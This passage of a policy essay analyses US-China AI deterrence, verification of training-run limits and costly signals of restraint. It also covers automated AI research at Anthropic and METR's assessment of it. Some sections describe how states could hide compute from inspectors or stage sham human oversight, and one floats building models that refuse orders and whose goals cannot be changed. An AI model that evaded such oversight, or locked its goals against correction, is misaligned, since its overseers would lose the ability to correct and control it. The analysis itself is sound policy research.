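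### Do they escape the conflict?

Under either plan, an army can protect its AI as thoroughly as it likes, so the direct contradiction in MAIM disappears. Mistakes should also do less harm, because a government that misinterpreted its rival's bunkers would probably build its own, which is expensive but much safer than sabotaging a laboratory.

Mazarr's second and fourth elements conflict, however, if both countries adopt them, because each would be trying to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding and dispersing its own. He writes mainly about what the United States should do, and the two elements fit together well if only one country adopts them. But American concealment would make China's intelligence about American AI worse, and poor intelligence is one of the dangers the plan is meant to reduce.

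A state preparing a bid for dominance would spend heavily on better models and protect them from attack, but Mazarr recommends the same steps to a state that wants only to keep up. He relies on the pledge of restraint to tell the two states apart, but a state planning a bid could make the same pledge.

Rivals have a further reason to see protection as preparation for attack. Missile interceptors gave the superpowers little offensive power, but each worried about what the other might do once it felt safe. Bunkers and backup generators could cause the same worry, even though Mueller is right that they also add little offensive power. Protection may also help a state overtake its rivals. RAND argued in 2026 that a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that was not first to develop advanced AI take the lead in the longer competition that followed. A Chinese planner who read that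 could reasonably conclude that American resilience was a way to win that competition as well as a form of protection.

The AGI Rideout strategy calls for more military adoption of AI, because countering AI-enabled weapons will usually take AI. This adds a difficulty, because it can be unclear whether such AI is meant for defense or attack. A system that defends ships against drone swarms needs fast detection and targeting, and the same abilities would help an attacker.

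The period when the United States and China are still securing their AI could be more dangerous than the period after both have finished. If both countries were well protected, neither would gain much by attacking. If only the United States were protected, it could sabotage Chinese projects with little fear of similar retaliation, and China might want to strike before the American defences were ready. It would help if both moved at roughly the same pace, but neither government could easily measure the other's progress unless the other disclosed it.

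Whether this is tolerable depends mostly on how fast AI could give one state a decisive lead. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, a rival whose AI is protected from sabotage is still only a competitor. If AI that improves itself could produce superintelligence in months, both plans would leave governments unable to stop a rival's attempt to build it, even if they could see it happening. MAIM would let them stop it, but with a higher risk of attacks made in error.

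### Separate sites

A possible compromise is to protect military operations but leave frontier training exposed, with the two in different places. Armed forces would run finished models at hardened sites. Companies would train new models elsewhere, at sites secured against thieves and terrorists but not against a major power. The missile-defence precedent would then fit better, because armies could again shelter what they need to fight while their governments left something else exposed. A rival could also stop a training run without disabling a commander's software, and a wartime attack on military computing would be less likely to destroy training chips by accident, as happened at Yandex.

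The Pentagon already has dedicated cloud regions. Vogt and Kollars say that a facility serving a model's users needs about half the power of a training facility, so the military sites could be smaller. Hendrycks and his co-authors want large AI sites in remote places so that an attack would harm fewer people, and Vogt and Kollars report that 67% of new American data centres are already going to rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

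Shared data centres save money because customers seldom all need their full capacity at once, and separation would sacrifice some of that saving. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an army needs 10,000 advanced chips in peacetime and 50,000 in a war. On a shared campus it could take over the other 40,000 from commercial customers when fighting began. At a separate site it would have to own them. At about $31,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's H100 in 2025, they would cost:

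40,000 × $31,000 ≈ $1.2 billion

Buildings, power and protection would add to this, but the Pentagon could afford it. A worse problem is what a rival would make of 40,000 idle chips in a fortified building. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. If fast enough connections linked the chips, the reserve could reach 10²⁴ operations, the scale above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training, in less than a day:

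10²⁴ ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours

The army could leave out those connections, since running many copies of a finished model needs them much less than training does. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal for distinct military hardware is similar. But the difference would be inside the building. An army would also find it hard to give up all retraining. Drone software has to adapt when the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, and a force that could update its models only at an exposed site might lose that ability early in a war.

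The training sites would pose a different problem because private companies own them. Mueller expects companies to resist paying for protection they don't think they need, but they would also dislike being ordered to go without it. Martin notes that customers of the cloud companies may now demand assurances against further disruption. An American president would have to tell a company to leave a campus worth billions of dollars open to Chinese attack, and then defend that decision to Congress. The arrangement would be hardest to keep once a war had started, because the campus would be the most valuable undefended target in the country and the government would have a strong reason to send air defences.

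## Could a red line and inspections separate adoption from a bid?

Rival states could avoid much of the conflict between adoption and restraint by forbidding only the activity most likely to produce a decisive lead. Armies could then buy as many drones and as much planning software as they liked, while rivals watched for the forbidden activity. Hendrycks and Khoja would forbid intelligence recursion, which covers fully autonomous AI research but not the AI-assisted research companies already do.

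The great advantage of this line is that it forbids no ordinary weapon or command system, but it does forbid something the leading companies hope to do. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier developers are planning for a recursion, and they quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A government that accepted the line would have to stop a commercial project that its own armed forces expected to benefit from.

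### How precise must the line be?

*Refining MAIM*, by Abecassis of MIRI, takes three conditions for a red line from deterrence theory. A state must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to detect the crossing, and they must be able to explain the line clearly in advance. Abecassis thinks a line around recursion does badly on all three, and worst on detection.

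Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. Much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable" that nobody has fully defined, yet people adjust their behaviour to the law. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which avoids such words, unusually fragile. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations, but rivals could start from a rough line and sharpen it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, the other side would learn from an early act of minor sabotage that it had gone too far.

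The comparison with law leaves out the courts. A judge hears both sides and decides what was reasonable, and the parties accept the ruling. Nobody could do that for Washington and Beijing during a recursion.

Vagueness is also less of a problem when the forbidden act is obvious. American policy on Taiwan, Abecassis's example, is deliberately ambiguous about what America would do, but everyone would know if an invasion had begun. A laboratory that stayed within a red line on recursion could not be sure its rivals would know it had.

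Abecassis's other main objection is that a state waiting for recursion would be reacting about as late as possible. He thinks a permitted use, such as AI that writes software by itself, is only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections set up to police recursion could later support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would draw an earlier line at once, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

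Outsiders can see chip factories and data centres far more easily than they can see how a laboratory divides its work. But armies and cloud companies also need chips and data centres, so the earlier line would restrict adoption, which the line around recursion was meant to allow.

### How much research does AI already do?

A ban on autonomous research also requires a recognisable gap between assisted and autonomous work. Most of the public evidence on that gap comes from one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described how much work its staff had handed to its model, Claude. The company released more figures in September, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The main outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian non-profit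 that tests AI models. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out the study's main numbers.

| Measure | Figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to Anthropic's main codebase that Claude wrote, May 2026 (Anthropic) | Over 80% | It counts lines, not their importance |
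| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 (Anthropic) | 8 times as much | The company says this overstates the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output with AI, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 4 times as much | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", September 2026 (Campbell) | 26% | It depends on what counts as leading |
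| Pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, compared with earlier (Lorica) | About twice as fast | Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. In one experiment, the company gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that used about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to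 full-sized models.

Claude's judgement is also improving, though from a lower level. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model in November 2025. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

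None of this is a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. It does suggest that a laboratory could go a long way towards one without crossing the line. Suppose that people still did a tenth of the work at a laboratory and AI did the rest in almost no time. The laboratory would then finish its research in a tenth of the time:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

That is Altman's decade in a year, and a company could achieve it while truthfully describing its research as AI-assisted. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments take time to run and people take time to check them. Anthropic already finds that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. But METR (2026) took the possibility seriously enough to criticise Anthropic, in a May review of one of its risk reports, for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

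There is still a case for drawing the line at full autonomy. Anthropic expects that once people leave the process, they will no longer slow it down, and its pace will depend almost entirely on computing power. While people are still involved, they can also object to what their employer is doing or tell someone outside. However, the line is meant to prevent a gap from opening too fast for rivals to respond, and that could happen while some researchers are still needed.

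The 2026 figures show a gradual acceleration, which fits the worry about salami slicing better than Abecassis's fear of a recursion that is over in days. That could change, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Could an outsider recognise full autonomy?

METR's experience suggests that the speed-up would be hard to judge from abroad. Even with the company's cooperation, its team could only narrow the speed-up to between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

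It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed even a line it drew for itself. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an evaluator it has shown private data can disagree about this, two hostile governments will find it much harder to agree.

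A rival can't rely on what a company publishes either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in the public version of its August report. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference is small, but a government deciding whether to sabotage a project would want to know which version it was reading.

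Foreign readers may also doubt the motive behind a disclosure. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June warning about AI that builds itself came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion.

A determined government could also meet the definition of assisted research in form only, by keeping a few scientists on staff to approve decisions that AI systems had in effect already made. Spies could not detect this by counting employees. They would need to know how often the scientists rejected a proposal and what happened when they did.

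Better measurements might make such a sham more difficult. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The computing power figures may be the most useful to a rival, because they would change measurably if a laboratory moved most of its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers. But the figures would help keep the peace only if laboratories in both countries reported them and each government trusted the people who checked them.

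### Does military demand feed the same research?

The programming skills that armed forces want in AI models for cyber operations also speed up AI research. Abecassis points out that developers improve models in general ways, so a company trying to build the best programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it means to.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use in a programme to protect important software. In a separate test, it made the code for training a small AI model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make that code run four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that real training wouldn't necessarily speed up by as much. Still, any defence ministry that wanted the model for finding vulnerabilities would also have received its ability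 to speed up AI training code.

Private money pays for most of this research, so military demand matters mainly because it affects which limits a government will accept. A defence secretary who has ordered that the armed forces get the newest models within 30 days of release has a reason to oppose any limit that would delay them, and can honestly describe the research behind them as necessary for national defence. Rivals would then struggle to tell whether the government was protecting a recursion or just its supply of better software.

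Developers can also improve a model after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools, and Abecassis notes that they can't fully foresee the results. An army that adapted a model for cyber operations might therefore accidentally make it better at AI research, at a site where no rival was looking for such a model.

### A duty to declare large training runs

If outsiders can't recognise the forbidden research, states might do better to inspect something they can measure. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspectors on the ground, who might also spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the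 Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from the science.

Daley, who is chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to show how the same trouble could recur. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and could carry out such a run only under monitoring. The agreement would work as follows:

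1. National laws would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter unnoticed.
2. A technical body under joint control would compare those records with lists of chips and with other evidence.
3. If something did not match, the body would ask for limited access to the site.
4. The two governments would have settled beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

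The agreement would give each side earlier warning of what the other was training, but it would not prevent a bid for dominance, because both countries could keep building better models for their armies and companies. Daley thinks they might want this arrangement if both expected to continue AI development, neither believed that a small lead would last, and the burden of an emergency response to a surprise would outweigh the value of secrecy. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have no reason to give warning. The agreement is therefore easiest to reach when states are least afraid of a bid for dominance.

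Daley's agreement is in one respect more promising than the threats in MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A state could instead threaten harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist blackmail. Daley's agreement avoids this circularity by assuming, without showing, that both sides already want some warning.

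### How fear of spying raises the standard of proof

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a later war. Daley applies this argument to a cluster of AI chips. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency and which sites supported its armed forces.

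Military use makes this fear much more reasonable. Since the strikes in the Gulf, general staffs have known that an enemy may bomb commercial data centres. An enemy could use a record linking military software to particular buildings to choose its targets.

Companies guard their secrets even when no enemy is involved. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That may be acceptable between an American company and an American non-profit, but China would be unlikely to accept an American assurance on the same terms.

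As inspectors get better at analysis, the inspected state may want to withhold more. According to Daley, a series of simple reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory ran experiments or how often its equipment failed. An analyst could learn more by combining those reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. A state also has to consider what future AI might extract from records its rival has kept.

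Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. Suppose a Chinese company shares a cluster with the army, and the operator sends hourly records of chip use to the joint body. Chinese officers realise that the records reveal when the army holds exercises, because the chips are busier then, so they insist on monthly totals. American analysts can then no longer rule out a short, undeclared training run, and senators who dislike the agreement cite this gap as proof that nobody can verify compliance. To win them over, the administration asks for the hourly records again and adds site visits, which gives the Chinese officers more reason to suspect spying than they had at the start.

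Exempting military clusters would stop the quarrel over exercises but leave a gap large enough for a bid. The gap would grow as an army used more computing power. An exemption might be tolerable for a few small systems on ships and aircraft, but it would make little sense for data centres that could train a frontier model.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

The senators' demand would be partly technical and partly political, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can estimate how large an explosion their instruments will miss and how often the instruments will raise a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept.

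Her history also shows how opponents can use a real weakness. Setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity muffles the shock, so a cheat might pass off an explosion as something smaller. This was possible but required suitable rock, a huge excavation and secrecy. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed that it could happen, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheat would risk. The science did not settle which side's standard was right.

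A calculation shows how the same dispute might arise over AI. Suppose an army runs 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 chips could perform this many operations in a year:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

Under the MIRI draft, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, the unexplained 1% would be enough for a dozen forbidden runs. Under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷, it would provide little more than 1% of one run at that limit. The same inspections could therefore be failing badly under the lower limit and working very well under the higher one. States can make verification easier by raising the limit, but they learn less about smaller runs that might still matter.

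Adoption may also matter because it increases the number of chips inspectors must account for. If the army had 1,000,000 chips and inspectors still accounted for 99%, the capacity that could be hidden would be ten times as large. To keep that amount from growing, inspectors would have to account for 99.9%, which would mean looking more closely at military work.

Daley doesn't think anyone can break the loop, but he has proposals for slowing it. His main proposal, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring so that the parties can separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what inspectors have collected and kept. He also proposes that both sides test possible methods of cheating together, against assumptions agreed beforehand. An opponent who raised a new doubt would then have to show that the suspected method worked.

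Joint testing has a precedent. A group of scientists from many countries worked for two decades on methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI development would outpace any group that worked that slowly. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that begin unofficially and involve chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and government agencies. This seems worth doing even if no treaty follows, because governments would at least learn which of their doubts had a technical basis.

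### What can the verification tools do?

The most developed proposals rely on the chips themselves. In a process called attestation, a chip signs a record of its work with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. An inspector with the matching public key can then confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody changed it. Commercial chips already offer limited forms of attestation, mainly so that customers can check that a cloud company is running their software securely.

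Those customers are not usually trying to defeat the chip, but a state that owned the hardware could take it apart in a laboratory and try to copy the key. It could also hide chips that never reported to anyone. If China made its own chips, American inspectors would have to trust keys installed by Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about American designs.

Cryptography can reduce how much a state has to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without disclosing the underlying information. A laboratory might prove that a run stayed under a computing limit while keeping its methods secret. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what an inspector learns, provided its assumptions hold. But the proof covers only the computing that the laboratory submits. It can't rule out other runs, so inspectors would still need a reliable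 count of chips.

Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has shown a way to measure and reduce the information that checks give away in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the method would work across a whole agreement, against a state that tried to combine the results with everything its spies had found. Whether any monitoring of frontier computing could keep secrets from such an adversary is, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

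In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that early work on checking chips' locations and using AI to inspect data centres was promising. An AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the site was following the rules, though each government would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. A month earlier, Arnold had argued in AI Frontiers that states should not depend on tools that might arrive only after AI had passed the dangerous stage. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, still listed how to monitor known computing power among their open research questions that year. By late 2026 the basic methods looked more plausible, but nobody had publicly tested them against a major power.

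Such a test would be harder to arrange with armed forces. A company might let outsiders install monitoring equipment on spare chips and try to cheat it. A defence ministry would be reluctant to do this on a network that carried war plans, yet that is where an agreement would most need the equipment to work. The two governments could begin with unclassified military clusters, such as those used for logistics, and learn something about the equipment and each other's habits.

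Inspections need to be fast as well as accurate, because inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model have evidence of a breach but can't give useful warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase by stages, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. Anthropic is pessimistic about even detecting a secret run, and considers one far easier to hide than a missile silo. The comparison is fairest for smaller runs, since the largest still need a lot of electricity and thousands of connected chips.

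### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

Daley considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, because a large training run is a visible industrial operation that produces evidence before the model is finished. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers find better methods.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had once taken nine times as many:

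3² × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴

Now suppose that AI doubled the pace of this research, so that two years brought four years' worth of progress:

3⁴ × 10²⁴ = 8.1 × 10²⁵

The same limit would then allow a model that had originally needed 81 times the permitted computing. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but this does not mean that efficiency was rising at this rate. The example does show that automated research could weaken the threshold well before anyone called it a recursion. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would bring more ordinary work under inspection and make the unexplained share of military computing more important.

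Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more computing power when it answers a question, which is called inference-time computing. A reasoning model, for example, may try several approaches and check its work before replying. Daley points out that this can add abilities without a new training run. A duty to declare training would not cover those abilities.

A threshold on training runs would also miss much of an effort to use AI to build better AI. Thousands of AI systems would be reading papers, writing code and trying small experiments, which mostly involves running existing models rather than training new ones. Inspectors might learn of the project only when those systems were ready to train a successor above the threshold. By then, the most valuable discoveries could already exist as code that a rival could not easily destroy.

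Armies need large amounts of inference-time computing for ordinary military work. A command that asks a model to compare a hundred campaign plans will get better answers if the model can spend longer on each. The data centre it builds for this could also run a hundred thousand automated researchers at night, and they would not need to start a training run that any state had promised to declare.

States could close this gap by limiting the total number of advanced chips, regardless of their use. Inspectors could count hardware more easily than they could interpret software, and the limit would cover training, inference and recursion. But it would also cap how much AI an army could use. Generals who could accept a ban on autonomous research because it left their own plans untouched would now have to decide whether they could fight with fewer chips than they wanted, and whether they believed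 the other side was also keeping to the limit.

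## How could an arming state show that it will not seek dominance?

A limit on chips would show a rival how much computing a state had, but not what the state would do with the power it gained. A state whose programmes look ambiguous from outside can still try to convince rivals of its intentions, and Patell and Guest have studied how the United States might do so. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even after acquiring AI that would make doing so easy. This standard is looser than those of the other schemes, because the United States could go on building more capable AI, and even gain a decisive strategic advantage, as long as its rivals believed that it would not abuse that advantage.

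One argument for restraint rests on American self-interest. A preventive war with China would be terrible for the United States even if it won, so it may be reasonable to give up the ability to subjugate China if doing so makes that war less likely. The United States made a similar choice at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of trying harder to make them capable of winning a nuclear war.

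A rival that is arming will find it hard to convince Beijing that it will not seek dominance. Private diplomatic assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk, because a government loses nothing by giving them, whatever it intends. A costly signal is more persuasive because a state that did seek dominance would lose too much by sending it.

### Promises that must outlast the balance of power

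A promise of restraint has to hold even after the state that made it has become far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. How the United States acts today, while China can retaliate, may be weak evidence of how it would act once China can't. Penalties also lose their force as a state grows richer. Forfeiting $100 billion would hurt the American government now, but might matter little after AI had multiplied the size of the economy.

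The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Theorists call a state's hidden intentions its "type", and most models of signalling keep the type fixed. But elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds. A rival may also expect any government to grow more aggressive as it nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how someone would use it.

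The history of arms control gives rivals some reason for doubt. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after three decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, ended in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). These treaties covered weapons that each side could count, and none had to survive one party becoming overwhelmingly stronger than the other.

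### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists distinguish costly signals by when the state incurs the loss and whether its later conduct affects it. Most of the standard examples concern threats, such as a government trying to prove that it will fight. Patell and Guest adapt them to promises of restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
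| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base in another country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

Tying hands is the most familiar method and works well enough in ordinary diplomacy, but it depends on someone being willing and able to punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling it as tyrants, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

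Sunk and instalment costs are weaker signals. The state incurs them however it behaves, so they do not discourage it from abusing its advantage later. They also do not reveal its intentions, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a well-meaning one from avoiding a preventive attack and so would accept them at least as willingly.

A state using a reducible cost puts up a deposit of its own property and loses it if it breaks its word, so the signal doesn't rely on anyone's disapproval. This could work if the deposit were worth more than the gains from dominance, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

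### The signalling game

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper turn this into a game between two states:

1. One state is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival knows only the odds.
2. That state sends a signal, such as a promise with a penalty for breaking it.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
4. If the rival waits, the first state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to abuse it.

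The paper uses letters for the payoffs. With some purely illustrative numbers, they look like this:

| Outcome | Restrained state | Aggressive state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| The rival waits and the state keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and the state breaks its promise | 0 − penalty | 50 − penalty | −100 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Suppose the penalty is 10. An aggressive state that has gained its advantage gets 50 − 10 = 40 by breaking the promise and nothing by keeping it, so it will break the promise. The rival can foresee this, so the promise gives it no reason to relax. With a penalty of 60, breaking the promise would leave the aggressive state 10 worse off, so it would keep its word. In general, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance.

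If the penalty for breaking a promise not to seek dominance is large enough, a state will make and keep that promise whether or not it wants dominance. Its rival never learns which kind of state it is facing, but doesn't need to know in order to rely on the promise.

A promise of restraint can't normally distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones. If only restrained states promised, the rival would attack any state that refused, so an aggressive state would promise too. The exception is an aggressive state that fears that leaving its advantage unused would let the rival catch up and become a worse danger than war now. If the penalty for breaking the promise were also large enough, that state would refuse to promise and accept the war. This is possible, but the rival could hardly rely on it.

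The example also shows why burning money doesn't help. Suppose the state must pay a sunk cost of 30 to avoid an attack. A restrained state would rather fight, because it would end up with −20 if it fought and −30 if it paid. An aggressive state would pay, wait for its advantage and finish with 50 − 30 = 20. As the cost rises, the restrained state stops being willing to pay long before the aggressive one does.

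To represent the type-shift problem, Patell and Guest add a chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival then waits only if this chance is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being dominated:

20 ÷ 100 = 20%

This calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would break the promise. The calculation therefore matters most when the penalty for breaking the promise would restrain one set of leaders but not the next.

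### How much doubt would a rival tolerate?

The game is harsher than reality because it treats the decisive advantage as certain. Rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would abuse it. They may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case reassurance only has to last until they catch up. Patell and Guest are much more hopeful about restraint under these conditions.

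A simple illustration, which goes beyond their model, shows how much the uncertainty helps. Suppose that a rival attacks when:

chance of decisive advantage × chance of abuse × loss > cost of war

Keep the loss at 100 and the cost of war at 20. If the advantage is certain, the rival waits only while it puts the chance of abuse below 20%. If the chance of an advantage is 30%, the limit rises to about 67%:

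20 ÷ (0.3 × 100) ≈ 0.67

A government in that position could think its rival would probably abuse an advantage and still prefer waiting to attacking. If the rival's chance of gaining the advantage were 20% or less, the government would never attack, however bad it thought the rival's intentions were. Signals of restraint that would be too weak to prevent an attack if the advantage were certain might therefore be enough when it is uncertain.

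Adoption can eliminate this margin. A rival that sees an army reorganise around AI might raise its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 50%. The highest chance of abuse at which it would still wait would then fall to 40%. A rival that put the chance of abuse at 50% would have waited before but would attack now, although nobody's intentions had changed.

But a better army also raises the rival's cost of war. If adoption raised that cost from 20 to 30, the limit would go back up to 60% and the same rival would wait. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the rival would attack. Thousands of new drones make an invasion or a missile campaign more costly, but do little to raise the cost of covertly sabotaging a data centre.

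### Guarantees that remove the option

A state could try to make abuse impossible rather than just discourage it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A government might ensure that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed for dominance, such as designing radically new weapons. Or it might build systems that had those abilities but refused to use them to threaten another country's survival, even when ordered to.

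A guarantee of this kind would solve both the power-shift and type-shift problems, because it would hold however strong the state became and whoever led it. Nobody knows how to provide one. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away, so a rival would have to know that nobody had altered the model since the last check. The rival would also have to know that the state had no secret model.

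Even a perfectly obedient model could help scientists with research that somebody else turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers might try to make each generation refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits, but this would mean deliberately creating systems whose goals people couldn't change. That is dangerous if the goals are slightly wrong, and someone could use the same method to lock in principles much worse than respect for sovereignty.

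Military customers want models with fewer limits and refusals, as the Pentagon's disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI showed. They have ordinary reasons for this, since an officer planning an air defence wants software that helps without moralising. But these demands would give little reassurance to a rival that hoped American models would refuse certain orders.

### What Washington could do now

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, none of which they think would be enough alone. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Engineers could remove the written rule, but it would still be some evidence of official intentions, and public procedures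 for changing it would make it harder to remove quietly.

The government could also restrict its own use of AI, for example by limiting access to models without the sovereignty rules, recording every removal of those rules and having auditors check the records. Or it could appoint officials with a history of caution about using force, but foreign governments may not know those officials' records well, and the officials may not stay long.

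Several proposals would give Congress more say:

- **Secret weapons.** The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive projects in special access programmes. For some of these, the defence secretary can limit reports to a few senior members of congressional committees and their staff. The government could rule this out for weapons derived from AI.
- **First strikes.** Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. The wording would need care. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled strike might take minutes and involve no soldiers in the ordinary sense.
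- **Covert action.** The president can sometimes restrict notice of a secret operation to eight congressional leaders, or delay it. Congress could set firmer deadlines. Sabotage of a foreign AI project would probably count as covert action, so the same law would give legislators more chance to object to that too.

These measures would work mainly by constraining the president, since breaking a law in front of Congress is more embarrassing than breaking a private assurance. They would also visibly change current practice, since Congress has learned little about the Pentagon's classified AI agreements. However, oversight can reassure Beijing only if it is public enough for Beijing to see, and legislators might approve of a bid for dominance.

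Some reassurances could also cause alarm. A new rule about AI-derived weapons might lead foreign analysts to conclude that the Pentagon had such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rule would be only weak evidence that the Pentagon had anything close to a decisive advantage.

Their near-term package also includes chips that prevent AI from acquiring or using certain dangerous abilities. These chips belong with the longer-term ideas because they could take several years to develop.

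### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three other mechanisms as speculative, and say that it is very unlikely the United States would accept them today.

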